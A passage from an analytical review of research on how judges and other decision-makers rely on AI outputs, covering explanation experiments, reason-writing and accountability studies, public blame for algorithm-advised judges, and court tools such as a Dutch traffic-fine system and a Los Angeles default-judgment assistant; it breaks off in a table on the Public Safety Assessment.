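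The designs also helped people more if they enjoyed demanding thinking, which psychologists call having a high need for cognition. Judges may fit that description, since they chose a career of reading long files, but explanations could still make such people rely too much on AI in some cases. Cau and Spano (2025) found that when the AI was wrong and showed low confidence, explanations of individual outputs reduced overreliance among people with a low need for cognition but increased it among people with a high one. The study doesn't show why, though people who like to think may also be good at finding sense in a bad argument.

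Raees and Papangelis's review lists cognitive forcing and second opinions among the methods that improved reliance. It lists feature weights, similar past cases and displays of uncertainty among those that had no effect. Only one or a few studies support each entry, so courts might use the lists to choose what to test, but not to rank the methods.

Miller has proposed going further and dropping the recommendation. The tool would give evidence for and against each possible answer and leave the conclusion to the user. In the tenancy case, it might list the messages suggesting that the tenant reported the leak in time beside those suggesting that she didn't. The judge would have to weigh them herself, and each entry would direct her to a document. But the tool could leave the March 3 email off the tenant's list, just as the chatbot left it out of the summary.

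### From car buyers to judges

Most of these participants were lay people. *"Just like I thought"* by Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) tested Dutch police officers, whose work is closer to the courts. The officers used a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system, software that uses past data to guide police work. The researchers varied whether a recommendation matched the officers' intuitive professional judgment and whether it came with an explanation. Officers trusted and followed the recommendations that matched their judgment, and the explanations did not affect their trust.

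It is encouraging that the officers did not follow the software blindly, but an officer who rejects advice because it contradicts his first impression has not necessarily found an error in it. This habit helps him resist the tool's mistakes when his impression is right, but it also keeps him from correcting his own. Similarly, a judge who already means to detain a defendant may accept a high score without checking it and examine a low one closely.

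Some of the findings about lay people probably apply to judges. Judges are also short of time, so they are likely to read explanations in place of some of the documents. The fact-checkers had two documents and five minutes per claim, while the judge in the tenancy case had 340 pages of correspondence. Judges may also take agreement between related outputs for independent support. Their experience with witnesses who repeat each other's stories could help them avoid this mistake, but only if they know that the outputs come from the same data or model.

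It is less certain that written reasons would make judges follow a tool more often. The car buyers had a hard task and didn't know much about how accurate they were, and the police officers' trust did not change when they saw explanations. An experienced judge may be more like the officers when she sets bail and more like the car buyers when a chatbot summarizes an unfamiliar area of tax law. The exact percentages won't carry over in either case, since they depend on how accurate the tool and the person are and how easily the person can check.

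The findings are also hard to apply to chatbots that draft judgments. In an experiment with yes-or-no recommendations, researchers can show the same recommendation with and without reasons and compare what people do. In a drafted judgment, the reasons are most of the output. A judge who finds the draft convincing has no recommendation without reasons to compare it with, and she may adopt its arguments before checking any of them against the file.

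## Experiments on having to justify a decision

Participants in the experiments on AI explanations read reasons that a machine had produced, whereas Hendrickx wants judges to write their own. Katz and Zamir (2025), in *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*, describe two ways this could restrain a judge. Writing can make her think harder, and she becomes more accountable once other people can read what she wrote. Any benefit from the writing itself would remain even if nobody read her reasons, but a benefit from accountability would depend on who the readers are and what they can notice.

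Much of the research on judges and reasons tests whether giving reasons helps judges ignore things that should not count, such as their dislike of a defendant. This work does not involve software, so the results may not carry over, but they are relevant because a judge should also resist the influence of a wrong risk score.

### A bribe that should not have counted

Liu (2018), in *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?*, tested how writing reasons affects the decisions of serving Chinese judges. In September 2016, Liu recruited 145 judges attending training courses in Zhejiang province. They read about a woman whom three men had robbed in her car. As the men fled on a motorcycle, she chased them and knocked them down, and one of them died. The judges had to decide whether this was legitimate self-defense or manslaughter, and choose a sentence. Liu's doctoral dissertation contains an earlier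 version of the article with the full case materials.

Some of the judges also read that the woman was a government official and that the stolen money was a bribe, which would be tried separately. The bribe had no bearing on self-defense, so punishing her more harshly because of it was a mistake. Liu had some judges decide directly, some first write down the arguments for each verdict, and some wait at least a minute before deciding.

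| Procedure | Average sentence in years, bribe mentioned | Average sentence in years, bribe not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Decide directly | 2.04 | 0.74 |
| Write arguments for both verdicts first | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Wait at least a minute first | 0.98 | 0.65 |

The bribe added about 1.3 years to the sentence among judges who decided directly. Among those who wrote first, it added about four months, which was no longer statistically significant. The evidence that writing narrowed the gap is weaker than these figures suggest, because each group had only 20 to 27 judges and the test comparing the two gaps was significant only at the 10 percent level. The bribe had no significant effect on the verdicts under any of the procedures.

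Liu also checked whether writing made judges ignore facts that should count. In another case, a waiter whose employer owed him three months' pay stole 23,172 yuan from his co-workers. Some judges read that he had recently left prison after a theft conviction, which under Chinese law calls for a longer sentence. The conviction added about a year to the sentence whether the judges decided directly, wrote first or waited. The judges who wrote first resemble the judge in the example of the 100 cases who learned to spot errors without becoming distrustful in general. The comparison is imperfect because they only had to explain why their own sentence was appropriate.

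Having judges wait worked about as well as having them write an explanation, so the extra thought may have mattered more than the explanation. Judges took an average of 206 seconds when they decided directly, 284 when they had to wait and 322 when they wrote. Those who wrote were less confident than those who decided directly (64 percent compared with 72 percent), although the bribe influenced them less.

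The judges who wrote first had to argue both sides, which an ordinary AI disclosure would not require. A judge can write "I used the summary as background" without considering why the summary might be wrong. Liu cites an experiment by Mussweiler and colleagues (2000) in which car experts were less swayed by a suggested price if they had discussed reasons against it. A court that wanted this benefit could ask judges to write down the reasons against a score before accepting it.

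Liu expects writing to work best against emotions, because judges know about that problem and train themselves to control it. He leaves open whether writing also helps against the influence of an irrelevant number, which people may not notice. A risk score influences a judge at least partly as a number, like the loaded dice in the shoplifting experiment. Judges may also fail to notice the influence of their emotions. Of the judges who answered a question about their own practice, 73 percent said that their feelings never influenced their decisions or did so only in extreme circumstances.

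### Reasons before and after the decision

An earlier experiment in the dissertation is closer to the situation of a judge who writes a disclosure after the case is over. The experiment used a case in which a poor man, taking his wife to the hospital in labor, hit another man with his motorcycle. The victim spent 56 days in the hospital and lost more income than the rider could easily pay. According to Liu, the law required full compensation, but sympathy for the rider was a reason to award less.

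All the judges gave written reasons, some before deciding and some afterwards. Of the 37 who wrote first, 24 (65 percent) awarded full compensation, compared with 14 (32 percent) of the 44 who decided first. The judges who decided first were also more confident, at 69 percent compared with 56 percent. Liu suggests that they used their reasons to convince themselves that the outcome they had chosen was right.

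This is a large difference, but it's debatable whether the judges who wrote first decided better. Liu deliberately used a close case. Katz and Zamir call such cases "hard cases", where the formal rule conflicts with what seems fair, and they designed four experiments to test whether giving reasons affects people's willingness to depart from the rule. A judge who follows the rule more often makes fewer mistakes only if the rule gives the right answer.

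Liu's experiment also differs from a disclosure rule. His judges reached the page for giving reasons after they had entered their verdict. A judge under a standing duty knows from the start that she will have to account for her use of AI, so she may be careful even if she writes the account last. But a form that she first sees when she files the judgment would come too late to help.

Another of Liu's experiments gives unexpected support to Hendrickx's technical explanation. The judges had to decide whether a man could leave his money to his mistress instead of his wife. Some first had to define a difficult, unrelated term from German property law. Of these, 27 of 40 upheld the gift in full, compared with 17 of the 37 others. Liu thinks defining the term made them think more deliberately. If so, writing a paragraph about how a chatbot works might make a judge more careful, even though the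 paragraph doesn't help her check the summary. But the simple comparison just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and a judge who pastes in a paragraph from the court's technical staff doesn't make a similar effort.

### A better defense of the same decision

Written reasons can improve without the decision changing. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide a real appeal from an international tribunal. They varied a weak precedent and some legally irrelevant facts about the defendant. The precedent had no detectable effect, but the rate at which judges upheld the ruling under appeal differed by 45 percent between the two defendants. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and other legal and policy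 points, but not the defendant's personal characteristics.

In this experiment, a reader could not have learned from the judges' written reasons what had influenced them. The judges wrote their reasons after the verdict and could not then change the verdict, so the experiment doesn't show what they would have decided if they had written their reasons first.

Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2021) found that precedent seemed to have a significant influence on Chinese judges in an experiment, although the judges rarely mentioned earlier cases in their reasons. The judges spent more time reading earlier cases than statutes and typically read the cases first. China prohibits judges from citing earlier decisions as the basis for a judgment, and most judges had said in surveys that precedent played at most a marginal role for them.

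The American judges wrote about a precedent even though it had no detectable influence on their decisions. The Chinese judges didn't mention a precedent that apparently influenced theirs. In both countries, the reasons matched what a judge is supposed to write. Liu and Li (2019), in *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, also found that judges use a range of legal techniques to justify decisions influenced by improper factors. An experienced judge may be better at this than a lay person because she knows more ways to support a result.

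An AI disclosure would have the same weakness. If colleagues disapprove of chatbots, a judge may write that she used one "only for background", and she may believe it. If her court is proud of its new software, she may credit it with a conclusion she had already reached. The item in Hendrickx's list about how far the output influenced the reasoning is therefore useful mainly where someone can compare the judge's answer with the draft.

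Having someone else write the reasons appears to be worse than deciding without writing any first. In the published article, Liu tested a procedure that resembled a judge leaving the opinion to a law clerk, and found that it reinforced biases. A judge who decides first and then asks a chatbot for supporting reasons follows a similar procedure, and the chatbot is unlikely to do the rethinking that the judge skipped. *AI and the Law*, a summary of Katz's research, describes six experiments that compared three language models with lay people and legal professionals, including judges. Requiring the models to give reasons had little effect on their answers.

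### Answering for mistakes made with automation

Psychologists have studied accountability and automation bias together since the 1990s, mostly in simulated flight. In NASA research reported in *Automation*, Skitka gave 80 students monitoring tasks based on flying an aircraft. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended what to do. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that their other instruments were always accurate.

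The aid gave no alert on six of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these events, while those without it missed 0.18. The aid gave a wrong instruction on another six events, and students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions, even though an accurate instrument on the same screen contradicted each one. The aid helped enough on the other events that students who had it still responded correctly to more events overall (89, compared with 84).

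The students thought the aid gave correct instructions about 82 percent of the time, when the true figure was 94 percent, so ignorance of its limits does not explain these mistakes. They underestimated the aid and still followed it when it was wrong, much like the uninformed students in Vicente and Matute's tissue experiment.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) then tested whether accountability would help. People who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer events and followed fewer wrong instructions. Wilkins, in a thesis on accountability and automation, also cites the experiment as evidence that accountability improves performance. It is the best support in this literature for the idea that having to answer for a decision reduces automation bias. However, the participants only had to look at the screen to find the correct information.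 A judge who feels accountable can look up the tenant's email, but she has no instrument that shows whether a defendant will return to court.

Professional pilots responded differently. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed, and made some of them accountable for their performance. Being made accountable had no significant effect. The researchers then found that pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to check the automation and made fewer errors.

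Pilots who felt more accountable checked better, but the researchers could not improve checking by imposing accountability. This is close to the distinction between feeling responsible and being answerable. Perhaps pilots already felt so responsible for an aircraft that an experimenter's instructions added little. It's also possible that careful people both check more and describe themselves as accountable, in which case the feeling did not cause the checking.

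Judges resemble the pilots more than the students. Judges already sign their decisions, publish many of them and face appeals, so another duty may add little to their sense of responsibility. The duty might still help by directing their attention to something they tend to neglect, such as comparing a summary with the file. The student experiment supports this, because the students had to answer for the decisions on which the aid could mislead them.

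Newer research does not settle the matter. *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing* (León, Chiou and Wilkins, 2021) studied 40 people who worked on a task alongside an AI system. Accountability made them share more resources. This is a form of cooperation, and it does not show whether they would have rejected wrong advice.

### The conditions for useful accountability

The psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the wider research on accountability in 1999. They concluded that people are most likely to think carefully and self-critically if they know, before they form an opinion, that they will have to justify it to an audience. The audience should be well informed, care about accuracy, have a legitimate reason to ask, and be interested in how people decide rather than in a specific outcome. People should also not know the audience's views, since they could then say what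 it wants to hear.

Suppose the judge in the tenancy case relies on the chatbot's summary, decides for the landlord, and then writes her disclosure. If she learns of the disclosure rule only after deciding, she is like Liu's judges who decided first, and she will probably look for reasons why the summary was good enough. If she knew about the rule before she opened the summary, she had a reason to check the summary while she could still easily change her mind.

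The likely readers also differ. The tenant knows what she wrote to her landlord and has an obvious interest in the answer. An appeal court knows the law, has the file and may ask how the judge reached her decision. A member of the public who reads the judgment online cannot know that an email is missing.

The judge may also guess that her readers dislike AI, in which case the easiest way to please them is to show that she did not depend on it. She could do this by checking the summary thoroughly, but she could also do it by disregarding accurate passages or overriding a correct risk score. If she did the latter, accountability would reduce overreliance by increasing underreliance. A disclosure rule is less likely to have this effect if it requires her to report what she checked rather than how much she relied on the tool.

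Readers who have no power over a judge may not affect the judge's decisions. In another experiment, Liu told some judges that law students at Peking University would discuss their decisions and reasons without knowing who had made them. The case concerned a man who drowned while rescuing a boy and whose insurance contract excluded dangers he had knowingly taken on. Sixteen of the 25 judges who expected this discussion awarded full compensation, as did 18 of the 29 others. Liu warns that anonymity may have made the test too weak. The result suggests that having readers is not enough if they can't connect the decision to the judge. It doesn't show that publicity is useless, because real judges publish under their own names.

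### What the public notices

Named judges answer to the public, and in some American states they have to win elections. This is more likely to make them review AI outputs closely if the public can tell a close review from a quick one and cares about the difference.

In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 7,651 participants. Participants assessed sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, by an algorithm, or by a human who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say. They considered the algorithm less fair than the human. This gap disappeared when a human reviewed the recommendation, even if the review was minimal.

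The gap closed completely among White and conservative participants, but only partly among Black liberals. They may have distrusted the algorithm, the courts or both, however carefully the judge looked at the recommendation, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that this group was better at noticing a cursory review.

Chen and colleagues use "human-washing" to describe the danger that nominal human oversight can make a flawed algorithmic process look legitimate. A court could improve its reputation for fairness by announcing that a judge reviews every risk score, however brief the review. Hendrickx counts legitimacy among the goals of giving reasons, and a disclosure might achieve it without improving any decision. Participants rated how fair the decisions seemed, so their approval does not show that the decisions were right.

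People may care more about the judge's own judgment after something has gone wrong. In *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024) asked people how much they blamed the judge in a story. The judge put a repeat drunk driver on probation, and the man then drove drunk again and killed a pedestrian. In some versions the judge decided alone, and in others he followed or rejected advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both.

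In the first study, 2,765 people from two representative US samples blamed a judge who had followed an algorithm's advice to grant probation about 9 percent more than a judge who had decided alone. They blamed a judge who had rejected its advice to jail the defendant about 6 percent more than one who had decided alone. These results contradicted many scholars' expectations that following an algorithm's advice would protect a judge from blame and that rejecting it would expose him to more blame than following it. Blame did not differ significantly between a judge advised by an algorithm and one advised by a probation officer. Participants also blamed the algorithm, but this did not reduce the blame they placed on the judge.

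These effects were small and did not change people's willingness to vote for the judge. A second study, with 1,423 people, found no significant difference between a judge who decided alone and one who followed or rejected the algorithm. Together, the studies suggest that an algorithm neither protects a judge from blame nor adds much to it.

When the judge rejected the algorithm's advice, people with the most trust in experts blamed him about 33 percent more than people with the least trust. When he followed it, they appeared to blame him somewhat less, but that difference was not statistically significant. A judge whose voters trust experts may therefore have some reason to follow the tool, even though judges in general have no such reason.

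Ozer and colleagues also asked whose judgment the decision should have reflected. When the judge had followed the algorithm, people were more likely to think he should have relied more on his own judgment, and those who thought so blamed him more. One participant wrote that judges "hold the office". The researchers caution that this kind of analysis cannot firmly establish what caused the blame.

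This seems to conflict with the finding that minimal review is enough for people to consider a procedure fair. But Chen and colleagues asked about fairness, while Ozer and colleagues asked about blame after a death. People might accept a quick review at first but object to it if something bad happens later. Ozer and colleagues did not test this directly, because they varied whether the judge followed the advice, not how closely he had examined it.

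Blame after a disaster would also be a poor guide to accuracy, because the public can see when a released man kills someone but not when a detained man would have stayed out of trouble. A judge who responded to this pressure would detain more people, including some whom the tool had correctly rated as low risk.

Ozer and colleagues recommend that judges be able to explain why an algorithm influenced them, not just repeat its result. But their experiments did not include a judge who gave such an explanation, so they don't show whether explaining would reduce blame, or whether the prospect of blame would make a judge explain more carefully. The participants were also members of the public, and real judges may fear blame that the public would not assign.

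### Readers who can catch a mistake

If any human review satisfies the public, telling people about the review gives a judge little reason to spend more time on it. The sentence "I reviewed the score and reached my own decision" would reassure most readers whether or not the judge had done any real work. Readers can influence how carefully a judge reviews the score only if some of them can find errors and act on them.

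The earlier calculation about checking can include this. A judge who thinks only of her own interests loses nothing from a mistake that nobody finds. For her, a check is worthwhile if the chance of a mistake (*p*), times the chance that somebody catches it (*q*), times the loss to her if they do (*L*), exceeds the effort of checking (*c*):

*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*

Suppose the summary has a 10 percent chance of containing a serious mistake, and a reversal on appeal would be as bad for the judge as losing 200 minutes of work. If nobody else sees the summary, the chance that anyone catches the mistake might be 5 percent, so it is worth her spending up to 0.1 × 0.05 × 200 = 1 minute on checking. If the court sends the summary to both parties and that chance rises to 60 percent, it is worth spending up to 12 minutes. The figures are invented and assume that a check always finds the mistake, but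 they show why whether others can read the output can matter more than how long the disclosure is.

Most judges also want to get the case right, so they have a reason to check the summary even if nobody would know whether they had. Outside readers matter most when the judge has a full court list or is confident that the summary is accurate.

The opposing parties are well placed to be these readers. The tenant and the landlord will each complain about a missing email that helps their own side, so between them they have reasons to look for errors in either direction. But a tenant without a lawyer may not realize that she can appeal because of a faulty summary, and knowing only that the judge used AI doesn't show her where to look.

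Appeal courts can demand more, but they don't always do so. In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence largely because the trial judge said it would have been the same without the COMPAS score. Given the experiments by Spamann and Klöhn and by Liu and Li, a judge's own account of what influenced her seems to be weak evidence. To review a decision more closely, an appeal court could ask which documents the judge had compared with the output, and send the case back if she had relied on a disputed summary without opening the file.

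This would work less well for risk scores, because no document in the file can show a prediction to be wrong. An appeal court could still ask whether the judge had considered facts the score left out, such as a new job or a completed treatment program.

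## Two court tools tested with legal users

Researchers seldom test legal software on the people who would use it. In *Transdisciplinary research as a way forward in AI & Law*, Bex cites a 2015 count in which only 7 percent of journal articles about legal AI applications tested whether the tool was usable in practice. In his own informal count for 2023, at least 30 percent of such articles involved users in some way.

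Two court tools are among the exceptions that have been tested with legal users. Legal experts took part in testing one, which suggests decisions in Dutch traffic-fine appeals. Law students took part in testing the other, which checks debt cases in Los Angeles. The Los Angeles tool also shows users the passages behind each recommendation, so they can check it against the file.

### Traffic fines in the Netherlands

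A person who disputes a Dutch traffic fine first appeals to the public prosecutor and then to a subdistrict judge. In a case decided by the district court Rechtbank Noord-Nederland (2025), the prosecutor had rejected an appeal against a fine of 289 euros, so the person went to court. Both the person and a representative of the prosecutor attended the hearing, and the judge ruled as soon as it ended. He rejected the appeal and explained why, starting from the person's objections.

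Kolkman, Bex and colleagues (2024), in *Justitia ex machina*, studied an AI system for these appeals at a Dutch court. They used action research, which meant helping to develop the system while they studied it, and drew on interviews, observations, documents and an experiment with users. Their involvement let them observe tensions between the people who decide cases and the software, but it also meant they were assessing a system they had helped build.

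One of the researchers, Manuella van der Put, is a senior judge who had designed a system for traffic-fine appeals as part of her doctorate. This was probably the tested tool or an earlier version of it. According to Tilburg University's *Artificial intelligence can help judges improve efficiency and quality* (2022), her system extracted the facts of a case and checked whether the appeal was on time and whether the person had paid the fine as security. It also searched a database for similar cases and suggested the most common outcome among them. It could not yet give reasons for its suggestion, but van der Put expected a later version to take reasons from earlier judgments and assemble a draft from standard blocks of text. No court was using the system at that point.

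A judge can quickly check a deadline or a payment against the file, but the tool's suggested outcome is harder to check. Suppose an appeal resembles ten earlier ones, and the tool suggests rejection because judges rejected eight of them. The judge can read all ten judgments and still not know whether the camera photographed the right car in this case.

If the tool copied a paragraph from one of the eight rejections as its explanation, that would create another problem. The paragraph might be good law, but the tool would have suggested rejection because it had counted outcomes. In the terms of Sun's thesis, the explanation would be plausible but not faithful. Bex writes more generally that machine-learning systems work with correlations between pieces of text, so they cannot explain their outputs through legal rules as older, rule-based programs can. Hendrickx cites the Dutch study for a similar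 conclusion.

In the experiment, Kolkman and colleagues compared decisions made by the system alone, by people using it and by people working without it. They found that using the system affected legal experts' decisions. The study is valuable because few experiments on AI advice involve people with legal expertise, but its abstract doesn't report that the decisions improved. The tool might have helped an expert notice a missed deadline, or led one to give up a sound view because most earlier cases had gone the other way. Hendrickx also cites the study for her claim that pragmatic explanations reduce automation bias. The comparison doesn't support that claim, because it doesn't show what happens when users have to explain how they used the tool.

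Kolkman and colleagues conclude that AI is best used to support legal decisions, and that the way courts decide traffic cases may reduce some of the risks. The Noord-Nederland case suggests two safeguards that don't depend on anyone understanding the software. The person fined was in the room and could have corrected a wrong date, and the judge had to answer that person's objections whatever a tool might have suggested.

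### Debt cases without a defendant

The Los Angeles tool is for cases that lack that safeguard. A court can enter a default judgment against a person who does not respond to a lawsuit, and in Los Angeles only 6 percent of people sued over debts respond. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues worked with the county's Superior Court on the Default Assistant, a tool for these cases (*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, 2026). It covers lawsuits by debt buyers, companies that buy unpaid debts from lenders and try to collect them.

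According to Debt Collection Lab's *More Paper in California*, California requires debt buyers to attach evidence of the debt to the complaint, the document that starts the lawsuit. Before getting a default judgment, they must also supply business records and a sworn declaration that the records are authentic. The tool checks seven requirements.

| Requirement | What the reviewer must find |
|---|---|
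| Request matches complaint | The debt buyer asks for no more than it claimed in the complaint |
| Agreement to the debt | A contract, or a statement showing that the defendant used or paid the account |
| Sworn declaration | A declaration by someone with personal knowledge of the records |
| Balance | The amount owed when the lender wrote off the debt, with evidence |
| Last payment date | The date, with evidence, and a lawsuit filed within four years of it |
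| Debtor's address | The last address the lender had, with evidence |
| Chain of title | Everyone who has bought the debt since the write-off, with evidence |

The court's staff attorneys review as many as 30,000 requests a year, and each file averages about 55 pages. Worledge and colleagues estimate from the caseload and staffing that the attorneys have four minutes per case. That adds up to about 2,000 hours a year. The research assistants who audited old cases for the project took 14.1 minutes per case. At that pace, the same caseload would take about 7,000 hours.

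The audit covered 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment. In 4 percent, the researchers found a major defect that should have prevented the judgment, such as a lawsuit filed too late. In 10 percent, the court should have reduced the amount, and in 32 percent, the debt buyer should have corrected its papers before the court granted judgment. The researchers selected about half of the cases because a debt buyer had requested a default judgment, regardless of whether the court granted it. The court had granted all of these requests, including six with major defects.

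Three research assistants checked each case independently, and the majority view counted as the right answer. Their agreement was only moderate, by a standard statistical measure, on the balance and the last payment date, where the tool later produced its largest gains in accuracy. They worked through the same list of detailed questions as the tool. The study therefore measures how well people apply the court's checklist, and a debt buyer could meet every item on it while suing the wrong person.

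### How the tool cites the file

The Default Assistant converts the file into text and splits it by page. For each checklist question, it retrieves the four or ten pages that seem most relevant. A language model, GPT-4.1, then picks out quotes and tables from those pages. The software searches for each quote in the original file, replaces it with the exact wording and discards any quote it can't find. The model then writes a short explanation and recommends "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied". In one example, the explanation gives the date of the last payment as December 4, 2022, and cites a sentence on page 2 of the complaint. The user can open that page and see the passage highlighted.

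This method should prevent invented quotations, but the tool's conclusion can still be wrong. Suppose one account statement supports the date in the complaint, but another, on page 41, shows that the last payment was made years earlier. If the tool doesn't retrieve page 41, it will quote the first statement accurately and recommend "Satisfied". A reviewer who checks only the citation will miss the problem, just as the judge in the tenancy case could miss the email.

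Daily Journal's *Can AI reduce the work it creates*, a comment in the legal press, argues that a court should be able to see why a tool failed to flag an issue as well as why it flagged one. A list of the pages the tool retrieved would help. If page 41 was not on the list, the reviewer would know that it had not been checked.

### The test with law students

Worledge and colleagues randomly assigned 66 law students to review cases with or without the tool. The students first had 80 minutes of training, which a staff attorney from the court helped design. They then reviewed 12 cases each, with up to ten minutes per case. Both groups used the same checklist and could open the same files.

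Students with the tool were right about 94 percent of the time, compared with about 88 percent for those without it. This is a gain of 5.3 percentage points, or 6.0 percent in relative terms. They also spent 12.8 seconds (25.9 percent) less on each requirement. Both differences were statistically significant.

Pew's *Debt Collection Lawsuits Continue to Flood State and Local Courts* (2026) gives larger figures, stating that AI-supported review can reduce errors by 53 percent and time by 33 percent. Both numbers appear in an earlier draft of the study, *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* (2026), but they are the best results for individual requirements, the balance for errors and the last payment date for time.

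On its own, the tool was right about 93 percent of the time, averaged over the seven requirements. The students who used it did about one point better than they would have by accepting every recommendation, but Worledge and colleagues did not find this difference statistically significant, so it may be due to chance. The car buyers in Mishra and colleagues' experiment did worse than they would have by accepting every recommendation.

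### Which mistakes became rarer

Accuracy combines two kinds of mistakes that harm different people. If a reviewer misses a defect, the defendant may lose wages over a debt that the buyer hasn't proved. If she rejects papers that are in order, the debt buyer has to submit them again or loses a valid claim. Worledge and colleagues report what share of the defects each group caught and what share of its rejections were right, which is enough to calculate the number of mistakes of each kind. The table covers the five requirements on which some files had defects. Each group made 204 decisions on each requirement, some of them about the same case.

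| Requirement | Defects | Caught without the tool | Caught with the tool | Valid papers rejected without the tool | Valid papers rejected with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date | 32 | 29 | 31 | 42 | 23 |
| Debtor's address | 19 | 13 | 12 | 25 | 9 |
| Request matches complaint | 18 | 11 | 17 | 13 | 18 |
| Balance | 14 | 11 | 12 | 26 | 9 |
| Chain of title | 6 | 3 | 3 | 22 | 11 |
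| Total | 89 | 67 | 75 | 128 | 70 |

Students with the tool made 66 fewer mistakes on these requirements, mostly because they rejected 58 fewer valid papers. Missed defects fell only from 22 to 14, and most of that drop came from one requirement, that the request match the complaint. On that requirement, students with the tool also rejected more valid papers, so their accuracy rose by only about half a percentage point even though their decisions changed a good deal.

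The unaided students rejected too many requests, while court staff make the opposite mistake and almost never reject one. The test's clearest result is therefore that the tool reduces a kind of error the court seldom makes. Students with the tool caught 9 of the 11 defects serious enough to prevent a judgment altogether, and students without it caught 8. Worledge and colleagues warn that there were too few defects to draw firm conclusions. They also suggest that the benefit could be larger in court, because the unaided students already caught many defects that the court had missed, which left the tool less room to help.

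### When the tool was wrong

Worledge and colleagues count a case as overreliance when students followed a wrong recommendation but students without the tool got the same requirement right. They found a few such cases for each requirement, and report that students caught most of the tool's mistakes. They count a case as appropriate reliance when students followed a correct recommendation and students without the tool got the requirement wrong. The gains from appropriate reliance outweighed the losses from overreliance.

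This method compares different people, so nobody has to commit to an answer before seeing the recommendation. That makes it closer to court work than the two-stage experiments, but it can't show whether a given student would have made the same mistake without the recommendation.

The tool was wrong in about 22 of the 204 decisions on the debtor's address. Students who used it made 16 mistakes, so they must have corrected at least six of its errors, even if all 16 came from following it. Their accuracy was 92 percent, compared with 89 percent for the tool and 85 percent for students working alone. But they caught 12 of the 19 defective addresses, one fewer than the students working alone, and were more accurate only because they rejected fewer valid addresses.

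One possible reason is that a citation can more easily show that something is in a file than that it is missing. A student who can't find the address in 55 pages may reject the request, but a highlighted passage would show her in seconds that the address is there. If the address really is missing, the tool has no passage to highlight, and she has to trust it or search the file herself. If the tool cites a similar but inadequate passage, she has to notice what is wrong with it.

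### What the citations contributed

The study had only two groups, one with no AI assistance and one with recommendations, explanations and citations together, so it can't show whether the citations helped. Haag's meta-analysis found that most of the benefit of explained advice comes from the advice itself. The same could be true here, since copying the tool's recommendations would have produced most of the gain in accuracy.

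There is some indirect evidence that pointing to passages is useful. Worledge and colleagues describe an experiment by Nielsen and colleagues (2024) in which 206 law students worked with legal complaints. AI highlighting cut their time by 30 percent without a measurable loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. The Los Angeles tool also saved the most time on requirements that involved searching several pages for a fact. These findings support the argument for explanations that people can verify, but a list of page numbers without any recommendation might have saved just as much time.

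Further groups could settle this, with one receiving only "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied" and another only the highlighted passages. If people with bare recommendations followed more of the wrong ones than people with citations, the citations would explain the difference. Recording how often people opened the cited pages would also help, because the study reports decisions, time and confidence, but not whether students used the citations to check anything.

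### From the test to the court

Students had up to ten minutes per case but on average needed far less. The tool saved them 12.8 seconds, or 25.9 percent, per requirement, which implies about 49 seconds without it and 37 with it. For seven requirements, that is roughly 5.8 and 4.3 minutes, so even students with the tool took slightly longer than the four minutes available in court.

A court could use the tool to check files more thoroughly in the same four minutes. It could instead treat the 26 percent saving as a reason to allow only three minutes, which might leave staff no time to open the cited pages. Worledge and colleagues note that a shorter limit could make the tool look better at catching defects, because unaided reviewers would miss more of them. A shorter limit could also shrink the time saving, because both groups might use all the time they had.

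Experience could also make a difference. Staff who have reviewed hundreds of files may know where an address usually appears and spot a bad citation quickly. But they may also get used to a tool that is nearly always right and stop opening its citations, which a four-hour study can't reveal. The Dutch experiment shows that a tool can change experts' decisions too, so experience may not protect them. Both groups of students also had an explicit checklist, which the court does not use in a standard form but could adopt without buying any AI. Worledge and colleagues acknowledge that the checklist may itself have improved accuracy.

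The two courts differ most in who else can notice a mistake. If a Dutch judge follows a wrong suggestion, the person fined can object at the hearing. In a default case, the defendant is absent and the debt buyer has no reason to point out defects in its own papers. The reviewer may be the last person to read the file before the judgment, so it matters more that she can check the tool's work. Publishing an explanation of the tool would add little protection if the defendant never reads it.

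Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study of long-term use at the Los Angeles court. Stanford University (2026) has announced new funding for the wider project, which aims to give people without lawyers a fairer chance to defend themselves. The same court is also testing a commercial AI clerk for judges under a contract worth about $314,000, according to LAist. Its maker, Learned Hand, says it tests the product for accuracy and bias but has not published the results.

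## Risk scores in real courts and prisons

The law students who tested the Los Angeles tool used it for about four hours. Judges may see risk scores every working day for years, and researchers have compared tens of thousands of real decisions with the tools' recommendations. Judges often depart from these recommendations, so the fear that they always accept the scores looks exaggerated. It is less clear whether they depart from the right recommendations, and whether understanding the tool helps them do so.

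### A risk score with a public formula

American courts use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) shortly after an arrest, when a judge sets the terms for releasing someone until trial. It estimates how likely the person is to miss a court date, to be arrested again, and to be arrested again for a violent crime.

The maker of COMPAS keeps its method secret, but anyone can look up how the PSA works. APPR's *How the PSA Works*, an official guide for courts, lists nine factors covering age, the current charge and the criminal record. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016) sets out the formula and states that it does not use race, ethnicity or geography.

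The example here is an invented defendant, a 24-year-old man arrested for shoplifting. He already has a pending charge and one misdemeanor conviction, and he missed a court date last year. The last three columns of the table show whether each factor counts toward each prediction.

| Factor | His record | Missed court date | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age at arrest | 24 | No | Yes | Only if he is 20 or younger and the charge is violent |
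| Current charge is violent | No | No | No | Yes |
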